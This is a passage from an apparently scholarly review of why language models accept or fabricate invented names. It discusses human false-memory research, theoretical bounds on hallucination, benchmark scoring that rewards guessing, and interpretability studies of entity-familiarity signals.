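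The language model's result does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem does not cover systems that can check an exact record. Ray Barman and colleagues argue that the model's internal vectors still fail to separate lures from studied words, and that the model avoids the error by checking the list. They report the zero under parametric memory as well as under memory for the prompt, but the list was in the prompt in both cases, so neither entry tests what the model learned in training.

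All five authors are affiliated with Sentra and declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, another name for the same company. Sentra is building an AI product to organise companies' knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sentra.app raises $5M to build AI teammate to organize enterprise memory* (2026). The paper's conclusion, that larger models alone will not fix memory and that new designs are needed, suits that business. Readers can check the proof regardless of who wrote it, but the experiments are worth replicating independently.

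### Do similar facts crowd each other out?

*The Price of Meaning* includes one test of parametric memory. Ray Barman and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the 14,267 factual questions in the PopQA collection, without giving it anything to look up. For each question, they counted the "near neighbours", which are Wikipedia sentences with a similar vector. The model's accuracy was 100% on questions with fewer than 50 neighbours, 25.7% with 50 to 200, 17.0% with 200 to 500, and 11.3% with more than 1,000.

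The team concludes that similar facts interfere with each other in the model's weights. If so, a model should confuse names most often where it has learned many similar ones, which would help a forecaster. The wrong answers give this some support. The model named the wrong item from the right category at a rate of 69%, although the team warns that this measure is loose.

The analysis shows a correlation but cannot establish its cause. The neighbours came from a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, which may not reflect how many neighbours each question has in the training data. Questions with many neighbours may also be harder for other reasons, such as being about obscure members of large categories, like minor films. A fair test would compare facts that appear equally often in training but have different numbers of neighbours.

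Most of the fall also occurs between the first two groups. The first group's perfect score on obscure facts would be remarkable for a model of this size, so that group may contain very few questions. Ray Barman and colleagues do not report how many. Accuracy still falls by more than half across the other groups, and that part of the result is more believable. But all the questions are about real things, so the analysis does not measure how often the model accepts or produces names of things that don't exist.

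### How far the analogy holds

People and language models both tend to make their errors on items that resemble what they have learned. But the tasks differ in three ways that affect how much the human results can predict about models.

The most important difference is access to the original material. A model can reread its prompt but not its training data, although it can sometimes reproduce passages of that data word for word. In this respect, a person tested on a DRM list is more like a model answering from parametric memory than like a model with the list in its prompt. The low error rates in the table are therefore poor evidence that models will reject invented names.

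The lures also differ, because an invented name is more like a pseudoword than like a real word such as "sleep". In the experiment by Gatti and colleagues, people accepted new pseudowords less often than people usually accept DRM lures. They also recognised studied pseudowords more often when these were more similar to the list as a whole. Similarity evidently made items seem familiar whether or not people had seen them, so familiarity was a poor basis for telling studied items from new ones.

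Third, the questions differ. In a DRM experiment, psychologists ask directly whether a word was on a short, complete list, so a person who remembers the list well can safely reject any word missing from it. No model has read about everything that exists. Failing to recall a conference is some evidence that it doesn't exist, but the conference may be obscure or recent, and a model that rejected every unfamiliar name would often reject real ones. Users may also ask questions that presuppose the conference exists.

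### Can models tell where a memory came from?

Source monitoring gives people a way to reject a lure that feels familiar. Models have something similar within a conversation, but it is unreliable. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on a series of word pairs. The user supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. The models always recognised their own words when asked about each pair immediately. When asked at the end of the series, they correctly identified 76.3% of the user's words but only 38.5% of their own.

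Guessing would have given 50%, so the models tended to credit the user with words the models had made up. People show a similar bias with word pairs. Part of the average comes from models that gave nearly the same answer every time. For example, one version of Gemma 3 27B misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both rates to about 57%, which is not much better than guessing. After the delay, the models rated their confidence about as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

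Tracing a memory back to its source in the training data is even harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, asked GPT-4.1 questions based on scientific papers and had it name the paper behind each answer. Its answers scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citations scored 0.0 for precision. Citation precision was 23.0% on questions based on Wikipedia, where titles are easier to guess because they often name the thing in the answer. The scoring for the scientific questions was strict, since it accepted only the paper each question came from, but a score of zero still gives little sign that the model could link facts to their sources.

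Models can learn such links with special training. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* by training a model to cite identifiers attached to synthetic documents. Huang and colleagues extended the method to real documents. When they only added the title to the end of each document, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 2.4% precision on the scientific questions. Precision reached 32.6% when they also trained it on questions and answers that connected facts with titles. The software allowed these models to cite only titles from the collection, so unlike GPT-4.1, they could not invent a paper.

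In one comparison, after many repetitions of a set of documents, a model could name the right title 74.6% of the time when given the full text, but only 6.0% of the time when given just a question and its own answer. A model may therefore store information about a source that it cannot use when judging whether a memory is reliable.

Researchers might instead look from outside the model for signs of where a memory came from. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) tests a signal meant to show when a model is relying on its training instead of the text it was given. The signal's score is the chance that it ranks a passage the model probably saw in training above one it probably did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on passages from books, but between 0.48 and 0.55 on another collection, so it cannot yet substitute for a general record of sources.

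### What the analogy predicts

If models accept invented names because these resemble real ones, errors should be more common for names that resemble many real ones. A model should accept an invented drug name more often if it sounds like a dozen real drugs than if it sounds like none. The number of similar names may not predict errors by itself, though. People falsely recall fewer lures from lists they remember well, so a model should also make fewer errors about a group whose members it has learned in detail. The risk should be greatest for groups of many similar names that each appear rarely in the training data.

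The human results also suggest measuring closeness differently for the two kinds of error. When a model produces a false name, the counterpart of backward associative strength is how strongly the prompt and the real names related to it evoke that name. Overall similarity in meaning, the counterpart of gist, may matter more when a model accepts a false name.

*The same false names should recur across models*. People who hear the same list tend to make the same error because they share many word associations. Different models train on overlapping text, so they should learn similar associations and make some of the same errors. If models instead filled gaps more or less at random, their false names would rarely match. Testing this requires comparing individual names, because two models could each accept 11% of lures with no overlap.

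*Errors should fall when the model has evidence about the source*. A search result, a list of real packages or a catalogue of papers gives a model something to check a name against, as the word list did in the DRM tests. This should help most when the record is short and complete, and less when the model has to search a long conversation full of similar items. Training a model to remember its sources might also help it reject names that no document supports, but this is a guess, because Huang and colleagues tested only whether models could cite real documents.

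## Why does training leave models accepting false items?

Theorists have given three reasons why more training on true text may not teach models to tell false names from the real ones they resemble. A model that imitates text well has to write some falsehoods, a limited memory cannot hold enough to reject every false item, and the tests developers use reward guessing. All three explanations could be right, but they predict errors in different places and suggest different remedies.

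### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic can check a sum it has never seen. What a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday doesn't follow from any rule, so a model that has not read about it can only guess. The word "sandwich" is a good prediction after "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna", but nearly every sentence of this kind that a model made up would be false.

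Nobody can list the facts missing from a model's training data, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how common they are. Imagine ten statements of people's birthdays: four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three private individuals. Three of the ten are *singletons*, facts that appear exactly once, so the method estimates a 30% chance that the next statement will be about someone new. (Real estimates need far larger samples.) This *singleton rate* is a share of statements, so it is 30% even though three of the five people appear only once.

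Pretraining tends to make a model *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. In the birthday example, about 30% of further text would be about new people, so a calibrated model gives about 30% of its probability to statements about new people. The model has no information about their birthdays, so about 364 of every 365 dates it gives them are wrong.

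Kalai and colleagues extended this result to cover questions and abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples of such facts satisfies:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If there are 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20% of them singletons, and each question has 364 wrong answers, a calibrated model (δ = 0) has an error rate of at least 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound is much weaker for small training sets, falling to about 8% with one million examples.

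Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), changing how much of the training data was new in their simulations changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. However, the size of the effect varied greatly with the model's type, its capacity and the data, so the bound can't give one exact formula for all models. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated, so that they gave more probability to well-learned facts.

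### Writing is harder than judging

The singleton bound is a special case of a broader result. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will also write invalid ones.

They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, the model "accepts" a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. If there are V valid statements, then:

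error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − δ

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make:

1. *Accepting an error.* Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model accepts it, the model also writes it with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
2. *Rejecting a valid statement.* Suppose the model rejects statements that make up 20% of real text. Because it is calibrated, it also gives about 20% of its own probability to statements at or below the threshold. The valid ones can take up very little of this, since there are at most V of them and none has a probability above 1/E. The rest must go to errors.

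For example, 1,000 people have 1,000 true birthdays and 364,000 false ones, so V/E is about 0.003. A model that rejects 20% of the true statements and accepts no false ones misjudges 10% of the test. If δ is 0.01, the model must write false birthdays at least about 18.7% of the time (0.200 − 0.003 − 0.010).

The result assumes error-free training text and applies whether or not the model writes one word at a time. It depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

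Anything that makes judging hard will therefore cause errors in writing. Judging can be hard because data is lacking, as with birthdays, or because the model is poorly suited to the task. Older "trigram" models predicted each word from only the previous two, so they could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "she" and half with "he", such a model must get at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on.

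This theory fits cases where a model produces a false item better than cases where it accepts one in a question. In the version behind the singleton bound, every question has one correct answer, but a question about where an invented conference took place has none. Kalai and Vempala mention such a case, a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", but treat it as a separate cause of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when users' questions differ from the training data, which seems likely, but their theorem doesn't cover that case.

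Even for production, the singleton bound does not explain invented references, one of the best-known errors. Papers seldom appear only once in training data, since researchers list them on their own pages and several competing services try to index them all. There should therefore be little statistical pressure on models to invent references, yet they often do. Both teams acknowledge the problem and suggest that the models may represent titles poorly or lack the capacity to store them all.

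### A memory too small to reject everything false

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out how limited capacity would affect a model. They treat recognising facts as a *membership test*, where a huge number of items are plausible but only a small set is real. The model stores what it can about the real set during training, then gives any item a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be in that set.

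Programmers use a device of this kind called a *Bloom filter*, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To store "aspirin", the program uses a formula to turn the name into a few positions, perhaps 2, 5 and 9, and sets those bits to 1. Storing "codeine" might set bits 1, 5 and 7. To check a name, the program computes its positions and accepts it if all of those bits are 1. Every stored name passes, but an invented name like "plimotrane" might happen to give positions 1, 2 and 9, and the filter would accept it too. Allowing these false acceptances lets the row take up far less space than a list of names.

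Guo and Li calculate the least memory that any such test needs. Let P(x) be how often real items receive the score x, and Q(x) how often false items do. When real items are a tiny share of all plausible ones, the minimum number of bits per real item is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two distributions:

bits per fact = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

The test needs less memory the more often false items receive scores typical of real ones. For example, suppose a filter accepts every real item and a share e of false ones. Accepted items score 1, so P(1) = 1 for real items and Q(1) = e for false ones, and the sum reduces to log₂(1/e).

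| False items accepted | Minimum bits per fact |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 |
| 0.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 |

Each additional bit per real item halves the share of false items that get through, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero when the supply of plausible items is unlimited. When the supply is limited, rejecting every false item is possible but takes many bits. Recording exactly which 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are real takes about 31 bits for each of the 10,000, nearly five times as many as a 1% error rate requires.

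A model can also accept fewer false items by rejecting some real ones. With 6.6 bits of memory per fact, rejecting 10% of real items can cut false acceptances from 1% to about 0.4%. Eliminating false acceptances would require unlimited memory or rejecting every item.

### Why false items get high scores

Guo and Li prove that when a model has too little memory and its training score is log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, being unsure about everything wastes memory. The best strategy gives every real item and a minority of false items exactly the same high score, and all other false items a score of zero.

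Suppose a model can rule out 99% of false names from memory. It should give those a score of 0. It can't distinguish the other 1% from real names, so it must give them the same score as real names. If half the questions are about real names, about 100 of every 101 names it can't rule out are real, and the best score for all of them is 0.99. No cutoff can remove the false names in this group without removing the real ones too.

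That score depends on how often false names appear in training. If questions about false names were 99 times as common as questions about real ones, the best score for the same group would be about 0.5. The model still couldn't distinguish false names from real ones, but it would be much less confident about both. Ordinary text mostly mentions things that exist, so high scores are more likely.

Guo and Li tested these predictions in two experiments. In the first, they used 15,145 random 15-letter strings as facts and trained small networks, with 8,767 to 33,085 weights, to tell them from other random strings. The networks scored some false strings as high as the facts. The two sets of scores implied about 12% more stored information than the theoretical minimum for the networks' error rates. When Guo and Li put more emphasis on recognising facts, false acceptances rose sharply. When they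 put little emphasis on it, both sets of scores spread out, which the theory does not predict and which they attribute to the network's design.

The networks stored about two bits per weight. By the formula, a network with one weight per string would therefore give about a quarter of false strings the same score as real ones.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model. Guo and Li trained a small set of added weights to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (book identifiers). They gave the false ISBNs the same publisher codes as real ones, so the model could not reject them by their form. Across 12 runs, the stored information was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and results were similar for ISBNs and random numbers. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off between memory and errors.

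Both experiments trained models to sort items into real and false, a much narrower task than answering questions in words. The results support the mathematics in cases where names carry no useful pattern, but they don't establish that large chatbots fabricate for this reason.

The size of these chatbots also raises a difficulty for this explanation. At two bits per weight, recognising 100 million paper titles with a 1% error rate would take about 330 million weights, a small fraction of a model with hundreds of billions. Guo and Li reply that only a small part of a model's capacity goes to arbitrary facts, because grammar and reasoning do more to improve its training score and because training methods discourage pure memorisation. In the Qwen experiment, the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight. The explanation therefore depends on how much memory goes to a kind of fact during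 training, which nobody can work out from a model's size.

If memory is the cause, errors should be common even for items that appear several times in training, which would explain the invented references. More training on particular names should reduce errors about them, and so should giving the model a database to search.

### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach models to answer "I don't know", but they still often guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Both gave wrong answers, "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" from ChatGPT and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from DeepSeek.

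Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth was WildBench, whose scoring guide might give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing some fabrication.

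This can distort comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gave more correct answers than GPT-5-mini but also almost four times as many wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

When told that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The original gap in accuracy evidently came from o4-mini's willingness to guess.

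Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in each question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model is right with probability p, answering scores p − (1 − p)L on average, so the model should answer only when p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

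They tried this on four leading models, with and without a simple safeguard: the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and helped the other three as well. Stating the penalty didn't by itself make the models abstain often enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

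Changing the rewards used in training also changes how often models abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models that earned a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially the larger models. This supports the view that incentives matter, but it doesn't establish that benchmark scores made commercial models guess.

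The argument also doesn't fully explain acceptance, because the proof that guessing always beats abstaining assumes that some answer other than an abstention is correct. No date is correct for the founding of an invented conference, so a guess scores no points even under ordinary scoring. Models may learn to answer from tests where nearly every question has an answer, then carry that habit over to questions that have none. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues' experiments used questions about real things. A direct test would compare models trained with and without unanswerable questions on invented names that neither had seen.

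### Does abstention remove the problem?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define hallucination as any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function, and prove that every language model must sometimes hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues reply that a simple program could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues' definition would count "I don't know" as a hallucination.

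Abstaining can help a model avoid the errors implied by the singleton bound, but only after pretraining. If "I don't know" is added to the training text, a calibrated model will abstain only about as often as the phrase appears there. Post-training can make the model abstain more often, but this makes it less calibrated. δ is then large, so the bound no longer implies many errors. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

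The memory argument is harder to answer, because a model can abstain at the right times only if it recognises which names it has learned, and that recognition is itself a membership test. If an invented name passes the test, the model has no basis for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' simple program avoids this problem because its database stores every item in full, which takes far more memory per fact than a filter.

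The two sides also make different assumptions about what lies outside the training data. Guo and Li adopt a *closed-world assumption*, which counts anything the model did not see in training as false. A model would then be right to reject a real conference it had never read about. This makes the task easier, but their bound still applies, so a model would accept some false items even if it had read about everything that exists.

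*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes that a system will keep meeting new situations and that no finite experience can guarantee correct answers in all of them. In an open world, a model that doesn't recognise a conference is safer saying so than claiming that the conference doesn't exist, because it may be real.

### Counting errors without locating them

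These theories can set a minimum for how many errors a model makes, but they offer little help in predicting which false items it will accept. Guo and Li treat all false items as interchangeable in their proof. If someone randomly swapped the labels of all the items before training and applied the same swaps to every question, the average error rates for a random set of facts would not change. Accepting "levamisole dermatitis" therefore counts the same in the calculation as accepting any other false name. A Bloom filter works this way because its formula scatters similar names across unrelated positions, so "aspirine" is no more likely to pass than a random string. Guo and Li acknowledge that items are not interchangeable in this way for real language models.

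The singleton bound has a similar limit. Kalai and Vempala assume that statements missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true. They allow some exceptions, such as statements that other facts rule out, but no unseen statement may be far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) describes the idea behind this assumption as a lack of any reliable signal for separating facts from falsehoods outside the training text.

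Invented names often contain clues that they are false. A model may reject "Hama Battle of Fort" because it is badly formed, without recalling any particular battle, and still accept an invented name that follows the usual pattern. Even if a forecaster knew that a model would accept 1% of false names, these theories would give every name on the list the same 1% chance of being accepted. To rank the names, the forecaster would need information that the theories leave out, such as how close each name is to real ones, as in Ray Barman and colleagues' theorem about lures, or patterns fitted to the errors of actual models.

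## Can a model tell from a name whether it knows the thing?

To decline at the right times, a model must recognise which names it has learned. Researchers have looked for a signal of this recognition in a model's internal activity as it reads a name, before it starts to answer, and have found one in most of the models they tested. However, the signal mainly reflects how much the model can recall about a thing, which is different from whether the thing exists. Many models also fabricate even when the signal is clear.

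### Reading and changing a model's activity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token in each. To make sense of these numbers, researchers often train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite them as a sum of *features*:

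activations ≈ a₁ × d₁ + a₂ × d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a fixed direction (another list of 2,304 numbers), and each a is the strength of the corresponding feature at the current token. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

A feature can be active without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, researchers use *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction while the model runs and checking whether its output changes:

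new activations = activations + α × d

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows a thing. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace. If a model got at least two facts right, they labelled the thing known. If it got every fact wrong, they labelled it unknown, and they dropped the cases in between. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

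separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. For example, the top "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Across the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between these features and token probability was never above 0.07, so the features do not just measure how predictable the words in a name are.

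Nearly everything in Wikidata is real, so most of the "unknown" names belong to real things that the model can't describe. To get names that were unlikely to appear in the training data, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after that data ended.

| Share of new songs that activate | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the "known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| the "unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

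The rates for the "known" feature roughly correspond to the false acceptances in Guo and Li's membership test. These rates may be too high, because new songs often reuse old titles. At least 41% of the titles activated neither the "known" nor the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model, and at least 23% activated neither in the larger one, so an unfamiliar name does not always produce a clear sign that it is unfamiliar.

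Steering showed that the features can affect answers. When the team strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost every question about unknown things, and even one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist.

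The features came from the base model, which had not been trained when to decline, so post-training seems to have repurposed an existing signal. But the evidence is limited because the team had to add about twice the normal size of the activations, the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model, and strengthening the "known" feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall. Models retrieve facts partly through *attention heads*, components that copy information from one token to another. One head in Gemma 2 2B promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Such heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature makes them attend less to known names too.

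### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features strengthen or weaken which others. In one prompt, they asked what sport "Michael Batkin" plays. The model does not recognise the name. It answered pickleball when it was only continuing a sentence about him, but when it replied as an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

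The team's account of the difference has three steps:

1. Any question to the assistant activates "can't answer" features, which push the model to decline.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which push in the same direction. These also appear to be on by default.
3. If the model knows the name, features for that particular person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the other two groups. The model then answers.

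"Michael Jordan" triggers the third step, but "Michael Batkin" does not. When the team strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named apparently random sports, including chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

Other results fit less well. Strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples come from the successes.

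### When recognition misfires

If recognising a name switches off a default refusal, a name that is only partly familiar might switch it off by mistake. Lindsey and colleagues found one such case when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the team weakened them enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

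The model evidently recognised Karpathy's name but could not reliably identify what he had written. Invented names could cause the same kind of error. "Levamisole dermatitis" joins a real drug to a real type of skin condition, and features for either one might suppress the "can't answer" features even though the combination was not in the training data. Such a name would work much like a lure in the DRM procedure.

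The evidence for this is indirect. The Karpathy case is a false claim about a real person and a real paper, and it is a single case in one model. An informal forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, supports part of the argument. Adding Michael Jordan's features at double strength while the model read "Michael Batkin" raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction. A real person's features can therefore supply a false detail about someone else, at least when an experimenter adds them. Nobody has shown that an invented name activates a real neighbour's features strongly enough to do this without intervention.

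If a plausible name leads a model to draw on related knowledge, the resulting fabrications may be hard to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. The first kind involves almost the same internal processes as correct recall, and existing detection methods have difficulty distinguishing it from correct recall.

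### Testing the signal against the training data

A *probe* is a simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder: a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as "real" or "invented", from the model's activations. Researchers usually score it by how often it ranks an item from one group above an item from the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so it is hard to say what text a model was trained on. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, avoided this problem by testing the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a public text collection. They had another model write a similar-sounding substitute for the name of each real person, company or product in their test. The substitute for the cyclist Allan Peiper, for example, also sounded Australian.

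In samples of 1,000 names for each type of fact, half real and half synthetic, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the Pile, depending on the type of fact, and the median synthetic name between 0 and 2 times. A probe reading the last token of the name scored above 0.9 in models with more than two billion weights and somewhat lower in smaller ones. It scored highest just before the middle layer.

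The score may overstate how well the models separate what they have seen from what they have not. All the synthetic names came from one model, so the probe could have learned patterns in the names that model produced. The score may also understate it, because some of the synthetic names were probably not new to the models. The probe did worst on facts about where people were born or died, where synthetic names turned up most often in the Pile.

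*Contrastive Projection* (2026) matches real and invented names for length in tokens, so length can't distinguish them. Inside the model Phi-2, real names still brought up related facts, such as "alternating current" for Nikola Tesla and "radioactivity" for Marie Curie, while invented names brought up only fragments of themselves. In a related example, the fictional inventor "Ludvig von Vogelkirche" was still credited with the "first practical electric motor".

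### Obscure or invented?

Famous names are familiar and refer to real things, while invented names do neither. To separate familiarity from reality, Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, added names of real but obscure things. The study tested four models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each of these categories had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The study took its measurements at the last token of a question such as "Who is …?", before the model had written anything.

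Brzezinka used a trained probe and also a measure, which needs no training, of how widely activity spreads over the neurons in a layer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the total is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σaⱼ², and the sum Σpᵢ² is high when a few neurons dominate. For example, if 100 neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the sum is 0.01. The table gives the range across the four models for athletes, using the better of this measure and a related one based on entropy.

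| Comparison | Spread of activity | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

The models' activity separates famous athletes from obscure real ones at least as well as it separates them from invented ones. It is much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, which is the comparison that matters for judging whether a name is real. Even the scores in the last row may partly reflect differences in how the names are formed. The lowest of them, 0.70, is also close to what chance can produce. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and invented names and picked the best layer for each shuffle, one shuffle in 20 scored about 0.70 or higher.

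The signal also varies by degree, at least in some models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, divided 1,200 real Polish people and places into ten bands by Wikipedia page views. In seven models with extensive training on Polish text, the familiarity score rose with page views, with average correlations from 0.28 to 0.57. In five Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, the correlation was at most 0.11, although the probes still separated real names from invented ones. A popular name is therefore not equally familiar to every model, so a forecaster would need to measure familiarity in the specific model being studied.

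### Clear signals, confident fabrications

A signal inside a model helps users only if it affects the answer. Brzezinka found that the Bielik models almost never declined to answer, with two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. Familiarity also did not guarantee accuracy. The smallest model's activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under strict grading, none of the 42 famous athletes got a correct answer from it on all five tries.

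The Pythia models behaved similarly. Srinivas and colleagues had them complete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", where a model that does not know the place could safely write "his hometown". The models usually named a specific place, for synthetic people as well as real ones. Larger models gave more probability to wrong specific answers than to correct vague ones, while smaller models did the reverse. Pythia models have had no post-training, so their behaviour suggests that pretraining can create the signal without linking it to cautious answers.

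Post-training can connect a model's internal familiarity signal to refusal. Of the twelve models in Brzezinka's second study, only Gemma 4 12B declined on its own. Steering it one way along a single familiarity direction at one layer raised refusals about well-known things from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way lowered refusals about unknown things from 73% to zero.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a much weaker connection between detecting invented names and declining to answer in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Ferrando and colleagues steered successfully. They asked the model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. One autoencoder feature was active on 88% of the invented names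 and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined. Steering along the average difference between the two groups increased fabrication.

This result may conflict with the earlier one because the two teams changed features in different layers. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, which is too late to affect two of the heads that retrieve facts in this model, in layers 18 and 20. Ferrando and colleagues steered features in earlier layers. Neither team has tested this explanation.

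Only one result directly tests what matters most for forecasting, which is whether the signal predicts which unfamiliar names a model will accept. Among obscure and invented athletes, Gemma 4 12B's familiarity score in the middle layers did little to predict which ones the model would decline, scoring about 0.6 with a margin of error that included chance (0.5). Later layers predicted the model's refusals better. With only 42 athletes in each group, this test could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that the signal may separate groups of names better than it ranks names within a group.

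### Familiar things that are not real

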